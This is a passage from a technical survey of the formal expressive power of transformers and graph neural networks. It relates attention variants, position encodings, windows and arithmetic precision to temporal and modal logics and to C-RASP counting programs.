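These translations preserve depth, so known results about LTL depth also apply to the number of layers. For every k, some language requires k + 1 layers of future-masked rightmost attention. An example is the set of strings over {a, b, c} that contain k + 1 a's in a row, ignoring any c's.

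Without the strict mask, every position can attend to itself, and the transformers recognise exactly the stutter-invariant star-free languages, meaning those where repeating a token next to itself never changes whether a string belongs. They therefore cannot recognise the language of repeated copies of ab, which contains abab but not aabab.

### Leftmost and rightmost attention

The choice between leftmost and rightmost may look like a technicality, but Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025), in *Unique Hard Attention*, proved that with strict future masking the leftmost rule gives only LTL[P]. They translate a leftmost attention operation into the formula

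P(C ∧ ¬P C ∧ V) ∨ (¬P C ∧ D)

The part C ∧ ¬P C is true only at the first position that meets the condition. The first match is the same for every later position, so a formula can pick it out without referring to the attending position. But the most recent match changes as the string goes on, and finding it requires S.

The automata give another explanation. A leftmost head never selects a vector if an identical one occurs earlier, so its output depends only on its query and on the order in which different vectors first appear. For the tokens abacab, that order is the list a, b, c. Reading more tokens can extend this list but cannot change what is already on it, and there are finitely many possible lists. An automaton that stores the list therefore never returns to a state it has left.

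Rightmost heads can recognise the language "the last token is a", but leftmost heads cannot. At the end-of-string symbol, a rightmost head that scores all tokens equally selects the last token. In a string such as ababab, the list of first appearances stays a, b from the second token onwards, so a leftmost head gives the same output whether the string ends in a or b. Adding layers does not help, because LTL[P] cannot define this language.

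A rightmost head can imitate a leftmost one in two steps. The first step marks every position that has an earlier match, and the second finds the only match without a mark. If the mask hides earlier positions instead of later ones, the two rules swap expressive power, so the leftmost rule gives all of LTL and the rightmost rule gives only the fragment whose temporal operator is F.

These results make it important to check which rule a theorem assumes. Li and Cotterell mean the rightmost rule when they describe unique hard attention as stronger than soft attention. The survey by Lin and Barcelo defines unique hard attention with the leftmost rule. It then says that, with strict future masking and no positional encodings, unique hard attention gives exactly the star-free languages, which is true only of the rightmost rule.

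Fixed-precision transformers with soft, average hard or leftmost hard attention are all equivalent to LTL[P]. Jerad and colleagues therefore consider leftmost hard attention the better simplified model of real transformers. They also suggest that the equivalence may explain why trained transformers struggle with tasks that depend on the most recent instruction of some kind, and why positional encodings that favour recent tokens help.

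### Attention windows

Many models limit some of their heads to a window of recent tokens. With a window of k, position i attends only to the k positions before it, so the total computation for attention grows in proportion to the length of the string rather than its square. In their 2026 paper on local attention, Li and Cotterell prove that adding such heads to a model with global heads strictly increases what the model can compute.

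With a window of 1, a head computes the operator Y: Y φ is true at position i if there is a position i − 1 and φ is true there. With a window of k, it computes Y≤ᵏ, "at one of the previous k positions". For soft attention with fixed precision, strict future masking and no positional encodings, the exact matches are:

| Heads | Logic |
|---|---|
| Global only | LTL[P] |
| Window of k only | LTL[Y≤ᵏ] |
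| Both | LTL[P, Y≤ᵏ] |

The proof follows the one for LTL[P]. It is simpler for window heads, because every sum has at most k terms.

Neither kind of head can replace the other. In a model with L layers and only window heads of window size k, information travels at most k positions per layer, so the vector at the end-of-string symbol depends only on the last kL tokens. With k = 1, such a model can check the last token but not the first token of a long string. A model with only global heads can check the first token but not the last.

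Some languages require both window heads and global heads, such as the set of strings over {a, b, c} in which some a comes immediately before a b. The formula for this language is P(b ∧ Y a). A window head checks whether the previous token is an a, the feedforward network combines this with whether the current token is a b, and a global head checks whether both were true at the same position anywhere in the string. The model needs the window head to confirm that the two tokens are adjacent, and the global head to detect pairs too far back for window heads to reach.

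Copies of ab also become definable. Over {a, b}, the formula is

¬Y a ∧ ¬P(b ∧ ¬Y a) ∧ ¬P(a ∧ Y a)

which requires that the string does not end in a, that every b has an a just before it, and that no a does.

LTL[P, Y] still cannot define the language of brackets nested at most two deep. The automaton for this language can move between depth 0 and depth 1, and reading () returns it to the same depth from either one. After a long run of ()(), the recent tokens are the same at either depth, and a global head cannot identify which earlier change of depth came last. Li and Cotterell prove that a language is definable in LTL[P, Y] exactly when its smallest automaton has no two states that can reach each other and are both left unchanged by the same non-empty string. The automaton for copies of ab has no such pair, because no non-empty string leaves both of its live states unchanged.

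A window of 1 gives the most expressive models, since a wider window does not show the order of the tokens in it. Take, for example, a window of 2 and the strings …abab and …baba. In both, every position far enough from the start has one a and one b just before it, so all the a's there have the same vector, and so do all the b's. The end-of-string symbol then receives one a vector and one b vector in either string, so a model whose heads all have this window cannot determine the last token.

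However, narrow windows may require more layers. Y≤ᵏ φ means Y φ ∨ Y Y φ ∨ …, with up to k nested operators, so imitating one head with a window of k may take k layers of heads with a window of 1. If the number of layers is fixed, the wider window can therefore be better for some languages.

### Position encodings as extra predicates

Position information adds new basic statements, called numerical predicates, to the logic. Whether a numerical predicate such as "this position is odd" is true depends only on the position and the length of the string. Yang and colleagues show that if a position encoding takes only finitely many values over all positions and lengths, adding it to their transformers corresponds to adding a numerical predicate to LTL for each value, which is true at the positions that have that value.

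The languages these transformers recognise depend on how they encode position. The original transformer used sines and cosines of the position. If each of these repeats after a whole number of positions, Yang and colleagues show that the transformers recognise exactly the regular languages in AC⁰, the class of problems that Boolean circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve. These languages include the set of even-length strings, which is not star-free, but exclude parity.

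If any encoding with finitely many values is allowed, the logic becomes LTL[Mon], which has every numerical predicate about a single position. This logic goes beyond finite automata. Suppose that "mid" is true at the last position of the first half of a string of even length. Over {a, b}, the formula

P(mid ∧ a ∧ ¬P b) ∧ ¬P(a ∧ P mid)

defines the strings made up of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, which no finite automaton can recognise. Here the encoding has found the midpoint in advance, so the network does not need to count. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2023), in *Logical Languages Accepted by Transformer Encoders with Hard Attention*, give an example where the encoding does even more. A predicate that marks the last position if the length is prime lets the network recognise strings of a's of prime length. As with a separate circuit for each length, such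 a predicate could even encode a set that no computer program can decide.

Barceló and colleagues also proved that encoders with unique hard attention and no mask can recognise every language in LTL[Mon], given suitable encodings with infinitely many values. Their method for reading the next token shows how an encoding can replace both a mask and a tie-breaking rule. With positions numbered from 0, position i gives position j the score

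cos( π(2⁻ⁱ − 2⁻ʲ) / 10 ) ± 10

with +10 if one of i and j is odd and the other even, and −10 otherwise. The second term rules out positions at an even distance, including i itself. The cosine then favours the position for which 2⁻ʲ is closest to 2⁻ⁱ. For i = 2, the difference is 0.125 at position 3, about 0.219 at position 5 and 0.25 at position 1, so position 3 wins. The highest score is always unique, so ties never arise. The method requires precision that grows with the string, because the differences halve at every step.

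Whether LTL[Mon] is also an upper bound for these encoders was left open. The exact match by Yang and colleagues is for a different model, which has masks and finitely many encoding values. Lin and Barcelo note that masks add nothing when encodings are unrestricted, since an encoding can then replace a mask.

Even with unrestricted position encodings, transformers with unique hard attention cannot recognise every language in AC⁰. Barceló and colleagues show this with a language in AC⁰ that contains every bit string with at least two thirds 1s and none with at most one third. By a theorem of Michael Hahn, one can fix a tenth of the bits in a long input so that the network's output depends on only a constant number of the others. With those few bits also held fixed, setting all the remaining bits to 1 puts the input in the language and setting them all to 0 puts it outside, but the network's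 output is the same in both cases.

### Rotary encodings

Most current language models use rotary position encodings (RoPE), which act on queries and keys instead of adding a vector to the embedding. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair, as a point in the plane, by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair turns by θ per token, the query at position i turns by θi and the key at position j by θj, so their dot product depends on the positions only through the distance i − j. In the usual design, the first pair turns by 1 radian per token and later pairs turn more slowly.

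Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, prove an exact theorem for rotations that repeat. Fixed-precision transformers with soft attention, strict future masking and periodic rotary encodings recognise exactly the languages definable in LTL[P, MOD]. This is LTL[P] with predicates of the form "the position leaves remainder r when divided by m". The theorem has several conditions:

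- Every rotation, as the machine actually computes it with rounding, must repeat after a whole number of positions. Choosing a suitable angle is not enough, because the product θi eventually becomes too large for any fixed number format. The construction therefore stores one period of rotations in a table and looks them up by the remainder of i.
- To express a given formula, one may choose the angles to suit it.
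- Some coordinates must remain unrotated, so that the network can still compute P as before.

For the upper bound, the rotations at i and j depend only on the remainders of i and j, so the formula can list the finitely many cases. For the lower bound, a head finds the current position's remainder by comparing the rotation there with the one at the beginning-of-string token, whose position never changes.

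With the new predicates, LTL[P, MOD] can define the repetitions of any fixed word. For example, over {a, b}, the repetitions of ab are the strings of even length with an a at every odd position and a b at every even position. But LTL[P, MOD] cannot express that an a comes immediately before a b when other tokens may come between them. It also cannot define parity, because the predicates count positions, not occurrences of a token. LTL[P, MOD] and full LTL are therefore incomparable, because only LTL[P, MOD] can define the strings of even length and only full LTL can express adjacency in general.

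Conventional rotary encodings do not meet the first condition. A full turn is 2π radians, an irrational number, so a pair that turns by 1 radian per token never returns exactly to an earlier angle. For these encodings, Jerad and colleagues prove a weaker result that holds up to a limited length. A head can use the score

C · cos( θ(i − k − j) )

which is highest at j = i − k, exactly k tokens back. If this score exceeds all others by enough for their exponentials to round to zero, the head reads that token alone. With k = 1 it computes Y, and together with unrotated coordinates for P, the network can evaluate any formula of LTL[P, Y] up to that length.

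The limit comes from distances at which the rotation almost completes a whole number of turns. With θ = 1, k = 1 and the standard 16-bit format, the condition in the proof requires C to be about 2,000 for strings of 43 tokens. But 44 radians is almost exactly seven turns, so at 44 tokens C would have to be about 110,000, which is more than the largest number in the format. Other angles and more precise formats extend the range. Some combination of angle and format works for any given length, but this does not give an exact logic for conventional rotary encodings on strings of every length.

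Two published variants, P-RoPE and Resonance RoPE, use rotations that repeat exactly, and Jerad and colleagues note that their theorem covers both. Periodic position information also removes the disadvantage of wider windows. If a head can compare the remainders of positions modulo some m ≥ k, it can pick out the previous token from a window of size k, because no other position in the window has the same remainder.

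### What a claim about "transformers" has to specify

The table compares six designs, all with strict future masking, on five simple languages. "Adjacent ab" means an a immediately followed by a b, with a third token in the alphabet.

| Design | First token is a | Last token is a | Adjacent ab | Copies of ab | Even length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft or leftmost hard attention | yes | no | no | no | no |
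| Soft, window of 1 only | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Soft, global and window of 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Soft, periodic rotary encodings | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rightmost hard attention | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Rightmost hard, periodic sines and cosines | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A statement such as "transformers cannot recognise copies of ab" is therefore incomplete, because it is true of the first two designs and false of the other four. It leaves out details of the design, and some of these, such as a tie-breaking rule or the exact angles of a rotation, are easy to overlook. Such details also limit what one can infer about deployed models, because none of the exact theorems above covers a typical decoder, which combines soft attention, a mask that lets each position attend to itself, and conventional rotary encodings.

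Impossibility results are stronger when they hold across many designs. None of the six designs can recognise parity, nor can any transformer with unique hard attention, whatever encoding it uses. But this limit depends on how attention and precision are modelled. Barceló and colleagues construct a transformer that recognises parity using average hard attention, positional encodings and exact arithmetic.

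## Transformers on graphs, with exact and with rounded numbers

The results so far concern strings, but transformers also process other graphs, such as molecules and road networks. These graphs have no first or last vertex, and a vertex can have any number of neighbours. Ahvonen and colleagues found one logic that matches graph transformers with exact arithmetic and another that matches them with rounded arithmetic. Comparing the two shows that each kind of arithmetic allows something that the other rules out.

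### Message passing and global attention

The usual network for such data is a graph neural network (GNN). Every vertex starts with a vector that encodes its labels. In each layer, vertex v combines the vectors of its neighbours, usually by taking their sum, mean or maximum, and a feedforward network computes an update from the result and v's own vector:

new xᵥ = xᵥ + COM( xᵥ, AGG {{ xᵤ : v → u }} )

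The neighbours of v are the vertices to which v has an edge. After the last layer, a classifier turns each vertex's vector into a yes or a no, so a GNN computes a property of vertices. One layer is enough to compute "at least five neighbours have the label p". The network assigns 1 to each vertex with the label and 0 to the others, adds up the neighbours' numbers and checks whether the sum is at least 5.

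Information travels only one edge per layer, so a GNN with L layers cannot use anything more than L edges away. Attention has no such limit. A pure graph transformer ignores the edges and lets every vertex attend to every vertex, like a text encoder without positional encodings. GPS-networks, which Ladislav Rampášek and colleagues introduced in 2022, combine the two methods (the name stands for "general, powerful, scalable"). Each layer applies attention and message passing to the same feature matrix X and adds up the results:

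Y = (X + Attention(X)) + (X + Messages(X))

new X = Y + Feedforward(Y)

### What message passing can express

Graded modal logic (GML) builds formulas from labels with "not", "and" and the operators ◇≥k. The formula ◇≥k φ is true at a vertex if at least k of its neighbours satisfy φ. For example, p ∧ ◇≥2 ¬◇≥1 p is true at v if v has label p and at least two of its neighbours have no neighbour with label p.

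Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020) proved in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* that a GNN can compute a first-order property of vertices if and only if some GML formula defines it. First-order logic on graphs has variables for vertices and can refer to labels, edges and equality. To turn a formula into a network, they give each subformula its own column, as in the construction for strings. For ◇≥k φ, a layer adds up the column for φ over the neighbours, subtracts k − 1, and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. With k = 3, the sums 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 become 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1.

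The theorem holds only "relative to first-order logic", which makes it weaker than the exact matches for strings. It determines which first-order properties a GNN can compute, but GNNs can also compute properties that no first-order formula defines. For example, a GNN can check whether more neighbours have label p than label q by subtracting the sum for q from the sum for p and testing whether the result is positive.

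Whether a network can compute a property outside first-order logic can also depend on the network's details. For example, Soeteman and colleagues prove that GNNs with sums and ReLU feedforward networks cannot compute whether a node has an even number of neighbours. If any function may replace the feedforward network, one layer is enough, since it can count the neighbours and test whether the total is even.

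### Graded bisimulation

To prove that every first-order property a GNN computes has a GML formula, one first works out which vertices a GNN cannot distinguish. A graded bisimulation is a set of pairs of vertices, one from each of two graphs, that meets these conditions:

- The two vertices in a pair have the same labels.
- If u and u′ form a pair, then any k different neighbours of u form pairs with k different neighbours of u′, for every k.
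- The same holds with u and u′ exchanged.

Two vertices are graded bisimilar if some graded bisimulation contains them as a pair. Luo and Virtema (2026) note in *Unifying approach to uniform expressivity of graph neural networks* that this holds exactly when colour refinement never gives the two vertices different colours.

In an unlabelled triangle and an unlabelled hexagon whose edges all point the same way round, every vertex has one neighbour, which has one neighbour, and so on without end. All nine vertices are therefore graded bisimilar, so no GNN can determine whether a vertex lies on a triangle, although first-order logic can express this.

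*Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) explains the same limit by unravelling. The L-unravelling of a vertex is the tree of all paths of length up to L that start there. A GNN with L layers gives the same output on this tree as on the original graph, and the tree does not show whether a path has revisited a vertex.

### A relation that preserves ratios

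Graded bisimilar vertices can get different outputs from a GPS-network, because attention also depends on distant parts of the graph. Ahvonen and colleagues therefore define a stricter relation. The full type of a vertex v is the class of all vertices that are graded bisimilar to v. Unlike the types in the translation from automata to formulas, a full type has no limit on depth or counts. Vertex v in one graph and vertex w in another are global-ratio graded bisimilar if they have the same full type and, for some positive number q, every full type occurs exactly q times as often in the first graph as in the second.

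Ahvonen and colleagues illustrate the definition with three graphs that have no edges:

- Graph A has one vertex, with the label p.
- Graph B has two vertices, one with the label p and one without a label.
- Graph C has two vertices, both with the label p.

The vertices labelled p are graded bisimilar in all three graphs. The stricter relation separates A from B, because unlabelled vertices occur in B but not in A. It does not separate A from C, because the only full type in A and C occurs half as often in A as in C, so q = ½.

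No GPS-network with exact arithmetic can separate vertices that stand in this relation. The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Suppose that vertices of the same full type have the same vector before some layer, in both graphs. They then also have the same multiset of neighbours' vectors, so message passing gives them the same result. For attention, let nₜ be the number of vertices of full type t, s(v, t) the score that v gives each of them, and val(t) their value vector. The output at v is

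Σₜ nₜ · exp(s(v, t)) · val(t) / Σₜ nₜ · exp(s(v, t))

Going from one graph to the other multiplies every nₜ by the same factor, which cancels. The factor also cancels with average hard attention, where only the types with the highest score contribute. The feedforward network acts on each vertex separately, so vertices of the same full type still have the same vector after the layer.

So no such network can compute "at least two vertices have the label p", which is false in A and true in C.

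### From invariance to a formula

The next step uses a type of theorem first proved by Johan van Benthem. He showed that a modal formula can express a first-order property exactly when any two bisimilar vertices either both have the property or both lack it. His bisimulations do not count neighbours. Eric Rosen showed that the theorem still holds when only finite graphs are considered, the only ones a network can process. Martin Otto proved the version for GML and graded bisimulation that Barceló and colleagues used.

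Ahvonen and colleagues proved a version for their ratio-preserving relation. A first-order formula has the same truth value at both vertices of every related pair if and only if it is equivalent on all finite graphs to a formula of GML + G. This logic adds the global modality G to GML, where G φ is true if φ is true at some vertex in the graph.

The harder direction starts from a first-order formula that respects the relation. The proof repeatedly replaces a graph by a larger one made of copies of its vertices. Every vertex gets the same number of copies and keeps its full type, so the ratios do not change and neither does the truth value of the formula. Each step shows that the formula cannot depend on some feature of the graph:

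1. **Global counts.** First-order formulas are local, in the sense that each is equivalent to a combination of two kinds of statement. One kind describes the surroundings of v up to some radius ℓ. The other requires m vertices, far apart, whose surroundings meet some condition. In m separate copies of the graph, one such vertex guarantees m of them. "At least one" can therefore replace "at least m".
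2. **Short cycles.** Two copies of a one-way triangle can be rewired into a one-way hexagon without changing any full type. A similar construction with more copies removes all short cycles, so that the surroundings of every vertex look like a tree. The formula can then depend only on labels and on counts up to some limit c, along edges in either direction.
3. **The number of incoming edges.** Further copying ensures that incoming neighbours of the same kind come in groups of at least c, so counting them up to c gives no extra information. With c = 2 and ℓ = 3, each vertex needs 15 copies.
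4. **Incoming edges as such.** In a last round of copying, each copy of a vertex gets one fixed history, a list of the types on the paths leading to it. Two vertices that agree on outgoing edges have copies with the same history, so the incoming edges cannot separate them. Otto's original construction for this step did not preserve ratios, and Ahvonen and colleagues had to change it.

The formula can now depend only on the bounded-depth, bounded-width type of v and on which of these types occur in the graph. There are finitely many combinations, and GML + G has a formula for each. As in the translation from automata, the formula we want is the disjunction of the right ones.

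This explains why the global modality does not count vertices. First-order logic can express absolute numbers, such as "at least two vertices", but not ratios. Copying preserves ratios but changes absolute numbers, so the only global information left is whether a type occurs at all.

### The step function

The other direction requires an equivalent GPS-network for each formula of GML + G. Message passing computes ◇≥k as before. For G φ, an attention head with equal scores outputs the proportion of vertices that satisfy φ. As with the operator P on strings, a ReLU network with exact numbers cannot turn every positive proportion into 1. Ahvonen and colleagues therefore use a step function inside the layers as well as in the final classifier. It outputs 1 for every positive number and 0 otherwise.

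With this assumption, GPS-networks and GML + G have the same expressive power relative to first-order logic, for both soft and average hard attention. The upper bound does not depend on the step function, since the argument about ratios works for any feedforward network. It therefore also holds for networks that use only ReLU inside their layers, but this proof does not show that GML + G is also a lower bound for them.

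### The match with rounded numbers

With floating-point numbers, the logic becomes GML + GC, which has the counting global modality G≥k ("at least k vertices satisfy the formula") for every k. This match holds for all properties of vertices, not only those expressible in first-order logic. Ahvonen and colleagues prove it for soft and average hard attention, and for message passing that uses sums, means or maxima, again with numbers added in increasing order. Their proof also no longer needs step functions inside the layers.

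The upper bound follows from saturation. Sums over neighbours and over the whole graph depend on each count only up to some k, so formulas with ◇≥k and G≥k can describe every bit of every vector. For the lower bound, underflow lets an attention head compute G≥k.

The result for message passing changes in the same way. GNNs with rounded numbers and no attention match GML exactly, for all properties. They can no longer compute "more neighbours have the label p than the label q" on all graphs, because both sums eventually stop growing. Properties like this one made the restriction to first-order logic necessary, so with rounding it is no longer needed.

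### Relative and absolute counting

The table shows what GPS-networks can compute with each kind of arithmetic:

| Property | Exact numbers | Rounded numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Some vertex has the label p | yes | yes |
| At least two vertices have the label p | no | yes |
| At least half the vertices have the label p | yes | no |

With exact numbers, a single attention head with equal scores can express "at least half", because the classifier can compare the proportion the head outputs with ½. The same head fails with rounded numbers on large graphs, where its sums saturate.

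No other design with rounded numbers can succeed on all graphs, because capped counts do not show which of two large numbers is larger. An encoder cannot test whether its input has more a's than b's for the same reason.

The underflow test for "at least two" works as follows on graphs A and C. The value vectors contain f, the smallest positive number in the format. In A, the only vertex has weight 1, so the head outputs f. In C, each vertex has weight ½ and contributes f/2, which rounds to 0, so the head outputs 0. With exact arithmetic, the head would output f on both graphs.

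Transformers with rounded arithmetic can compute some things that transformers with exact arithmetic cannot, as the second row of the table shows, so a limit proved for real numbers may not apply to actual hardware. An exact network with step functions could imitate the rounding of any single number. But attention adds up its terms before the feedforward network can act on them, and the underflow test requires rounding each term before the addition.

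In practice, the exact model may still better describe behaviour on small graphs, because in the common 32-bit format the rounded head outputs almost exactly the right proportion on a graph with a few thousand vertices.

### Pure graph transformers and text encoders

Without message passing, the operators ◇≥k disappear, leaving propositional logic, which has only labels, "not" and "and", together with a global modality. Ahvonen and colleagues prove that pure graph transformers with exact numbers match propositional logic with G among properties expressible in first-order logic. If the numbers are rounded, the transformers match propositional logic with G≥k for all properties.

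For exact numbers, the proof deletes every edge of the graph, which doesn't change the output because a pure transformer ignores edges. By the theorem for GPS-networks, any first-order property the transformer computes has a formula in GML + G. Without edges, no vertex has a neighbour, so ◇≥k φ is false for every k ≥ 1 and we can replace it by "false" throughout the formula.

A text encoder such as BERT, without its positional encodings, is a pure graph transformer on word-shaped graphs, so the characterisation for rounded numbers applies to it directly. Whether the encoder accepts a string can depend only on how often each token occurs, up to some limit, and on the token at the position used for classification. The theorem for exact numbers does not carry over as easily, because its proof compares a graph with several separate copies of itself, and separate copies of a string do not form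 a single string.

Adding message passing along the edges of a word-shaped graph lets the encoder use the next token. A GPS-network can then check whether an a comes immediately before a b, with the formula G(a ∧ ◇≥1 b). But if a third token c can come between them, the network cannot recognise the running example, in which an a occurs anywhere before some b. For instance, cⁿacⁿbcⁿ has an a before a b, and cⁿbcⁿacⁿ does not. If n is greater than the depth of a formula, the two strings contain the same short stretches equally often, so the formula has the same truth value at the first position of both.

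Unique hard attention is unsuitable for general graphs because ties go to the lowest-numbered vertex, so renumbering the same graph can change the output. Strings avoid this problem because their numbering is fixed. Ahvonen and colleagues show that unmasked encoders with rounded numbers, where ties go to the leftmost position, match propositional logic with a "global-before" operator, which holds when some position satisfies ψ and no earlier position satisfies φ. This operator can express which token comes first, as LTL[P] can, but it cannot distinguish ba from bab at the first position, because the two tokens first appear in the same order in both strings.

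### Position encodings on graphs

Graph transformers often add an encoding of each vertex's place in the graph. A popular choice uses eigenvectors of the Laplacian, a matrix that records the edges and each vertex's number of neighbours. For rounded numbers, Ahvonen and colleagues handle any such encoding by adding one new label to the logic for each of its bits, and the proofs work as before. For example, an encoding with ten 16-bit numbers adds 160 labels.

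This establishes the match, but what the new labels tell us about the graph depends entirely on the encoding. Some encodings also give different results for two copies of the same graph. For example, reversing the sign of a Laplacian eigenvector gives an equally valid eigenvector, so the two copies can be encoded with opposite signs.

Soeteman and colleagues study a related case, in which every vertex has a unique number as an identifier and the network's answer must not depend on which numbers the vertices have. Identifiers can still increase what the network can compute. Without them, for example, a GNN that takes the maximum over neighbours cannot compute whether a vertex has at least two neighbours, because a maximum does not show how often a vector occurs. With identifiers, it can compute the largest and the smallest identifier among the neighbours, which differ exactly when there are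 at least two.

This advantage depends on how the network's output encodes yes or no. The difference between two identifiers can be arbitrarily small. Soeteman and colleagues prove that if the layers use continuous functions, and the final number must be positive for yes and strictly negative for no, identifiers do not make such GNNs more expressive.

Other work studies which graphs a network can distinguish. *k-Maximum Inner Product Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) gives an upper bound on the ability of GPS-networks to distinguish graphs, in terms of SEG-WL, a variant of colour refinement that takes structural encodings into account. The bound lets us compare GPS-networks with other graph transformers, but it does not determine which properties a single network can compute on graphs of every size.

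### Networks with a global readout

A global readout is a simpler way to give a GNN global information. In each layer, it aggregates the vectors of all vertices, usually by adding them up, and passes the result to every vertex. With rounded numbers, GNNs with a counting readout have the same expressive power as GPS-networks, since both match GML + GC.

With exact numbers, the comparison between GPS-networks and GNNs with readout is partly open. A readout that sums the vectors can count, so it can compute "at least two vertices have the label p", which no GPS-network can. It is unknown whether GNNs with readout can compute every vertex property that GPS-networks can. Eran Rosenbluth and colleagues showed in 2024 that GNNs with readout cannot do this for properties of whole graphs, but the result does not immediately carry over to vertices. A readout that averages the vectors instead matches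 GML + G relative to first-order logic, just as attention does.

The expressive power of GNNs with sum readout is unknown. Barceló and colleagues showed that on undirected graphs these networks can compute every property definable in C², the fragment of first-order logic with two variables and counting quantifiers. They left open whether the networks can compute any other first-order properties. Hauke and Wałęga (2026) found one, that the edges form a strict linear order, but their network used specially designed functions.

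*Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (Funk and Kojelis, 2026) shows that ordinary sums and ReLU are enough. It proves that a directed graph with n vertices is a strict linear order exactly when it has n(n − 1)/2 edges and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 two-step paths, including any that return to their starting point. For three vertices, that means three edges and one two-step path. The order 1 → 2, 2 → 3, 1 → 3 has both, whereas the cycle 1 → 2, 2 → 3, 3 → 1 has the right number of edges but three two-step paths.

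A GNN can check these numbers in six layers. Message passing counts the neighbours of each vertex, and a readout adds up the results to get the number of edges. A second round of message passing gives the number of two-step paths. Repeated readouts compute n, n² and n³, and the network calculates the required values from these.

Funk and Kojelis also found that this extra power requires unlimited counting both among neighbours and over the whole graph. If every vertex has at most a fixed number of neighbours, or if the sums over neighbours count only up to a fixed number, the first-order properties that these networks can compute are exactly those expressible in GML + GC. This holds even if the readout still uses exact sums of any size. The networks therefore don't have this extra power on molecules, where each atom has only a few bonds.

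Luo and Virtema take the result on linear orders to indicate that first-order logic is often the wrong restriction for logics without arithmetic, and that one should instead limit how far the networks can count. With such a limit, they prove a general theorem about GNNs that collect information from small patterns, such as triangles, as well as from single edges. The matching logic has operators for "the pattern fits here in at least k ways, with these properties at its vertices". Rounding also limits how far a network can count.

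Wałęga and Cuenca Grau obtain exact matches with neither rounding nor a restriction to first-order logic. They consider GNNs without readout for which adding vertices, edges or labels to the graph never changes the answer from yes to no. These GNNs match the GML formulas that do not use "not". The proof again needs a finite disjunction, which exists here because only finitely many of the unravelled trees that such a network accepts are minimal, meaning they contain no smaller accepted tree. A formula can describe each minimal tree, and the network accepts a vertex exactly when at least one of these formulas is true there.

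## Counting logics for models with more numerical precision

A transformer that rounds every number cannot tell whether a string of arbitrary length has more a's than b's, because its sums saturate. A transformer whose sums have enough bits can do this, so the logics that match it must be able to compare counts of any size.

### Precision regimes

Theorists classify transformers by how the number of bits they use for each value depends on the input length n. With fixed precision, the number of bits does not depend on n. With logarithmic precision, it grows in proportion to log n, which is enough to write down n. A count of up to 256,000 takes 18 bits, and doubling the length adds one bit. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that theorists often assume logarithmic precision. With unbounded precision, all arithmetic is exact. Lin and Barcelo also list polynomial precision, and say that the theorems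 they survey for exact numbers also hold for it.

With fixed precision throughout, a sum depends on each count only up to a cap, so a logic with thresholds is enough to describe what the transformer computes. With logarithmic precision, a sum over n positions can distinguish a count of n from n − 1, and the known upper bound on what the transformer can compute is a logic that can express "most positions". For exact arithmetic, most results are lower bounds.

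### Two programs in C-RASP

*Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) introduced C-RASP, a relative of B-RASP that can count. Each line of a program gives every position either a truth value or a whole number. A line can test the token, combine truth values, count the positions up to and including the current one at which something is true, add or subtract counts, compare two counts, or choose between two counts. The program accepts a string if its last line is true at the string's last token.

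This program accepts the strings with more a's than b's:

A(i) := # [j ≤ i] a(j)

B(i) := # [j ≤ i] b(j)

M(i) := B(i) < A(i)

On abbaa it gives:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | b | a | a |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| M | true | false | false | false | true |

A string over {a, b} consists of one or more copies of ab exactly when the a's are always level with the b's or one ahead, and the two are level at the end. A program for this language keeps the lines for A and B and adds three more:

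V(i) := A(i) < B(i) or B(i) + 1 < A(i)

W(i) := # [j ≤ i] V(j)

D(i) := W(i) = 0 and A(i) = B(i)

V marks violations, and W counts them. On abab there are none, so D is true at the end. On aabb, the a's are two ahead at position 2. The counts are level again at position 4, but W is still 1, so D is false:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | a | b | b |
| A − B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
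| V | false | true | false | false |
| W | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | false | false | false | false |

Yang and Chiang also define an equivalent temporal logic, in which #[φ] stands for the number of positions so far that satisfy φ. The program for "more a's than b's" becomes #[b] < #[a]. The one for copies of ab becomes

#[a] = #[b] ∧ #[ #[a] < #[b] ∨ #[b] + 1 < #[a] ] = 0

The depth of a formula is the largest number of #'s inside one another, which is 2 here.

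If we delete the condition B(i) + 1 < A(i) from V, the program also accepts aabb. With a as an opening bracket and b as a closing one, it recognises balanced brackets nested to any depth, which no finite automaton can do. C-RASP can also define the set of strings made of n a's, then n b's, then n c's.

Every formula of LTL[P] has an equivalent in this logic, because P φ is true if #[φ] is at least 1, or at least 2 when φ is also true at the current position. But counting does not seem to be enough to express all of LTL. Yang and Chiang suspect that C-RASP cannot define the star-free language of strings that contain two a's in a row.

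C-RASP cannot define parity either. On a string of 1s, a token test has the same truth value at every position. If a formula's truth value is constant from some position on, the count of positions that satisfy it then either stays fixed or grows by 1 at each step. Sums and differences of such counts are eventually linear in the position, and the result of comparing two linear functions eventually stops changing. So every formula's truth value is eventually constant on a string of 1s, whereas parity changes at every position.

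### Rounding everywhere except inside attention

*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* gives an exact match between this logic and a kind of transformer with soft attention, a mask and no positional encodings. All vectors have fixed precision, but attention computes

round( Σⱼ round(exp(sᵢⱼ) vⱼ) / Σⱼ round(exp(sᵢⱼ)) )

The network rounds each term, adds the rounded terms exactly, divides one sum by the other, and rounds the quotient. It never forms a separate weight such as 1/n, so no weight can round to zero just because the string is long. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang proved that a formula of depth k defines a language if and only if such a transformer with k layers recognises it, provided that a beginning-of-string token precedes each string.

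To turn "more a's than b's" into a layer, we give every visible position the same score. The values are 1 for each a, −1 for each b and −1 for the beginning-of-string token. After i tokens, the head's exact quotient is

(A − B − 1) / (i + 1)

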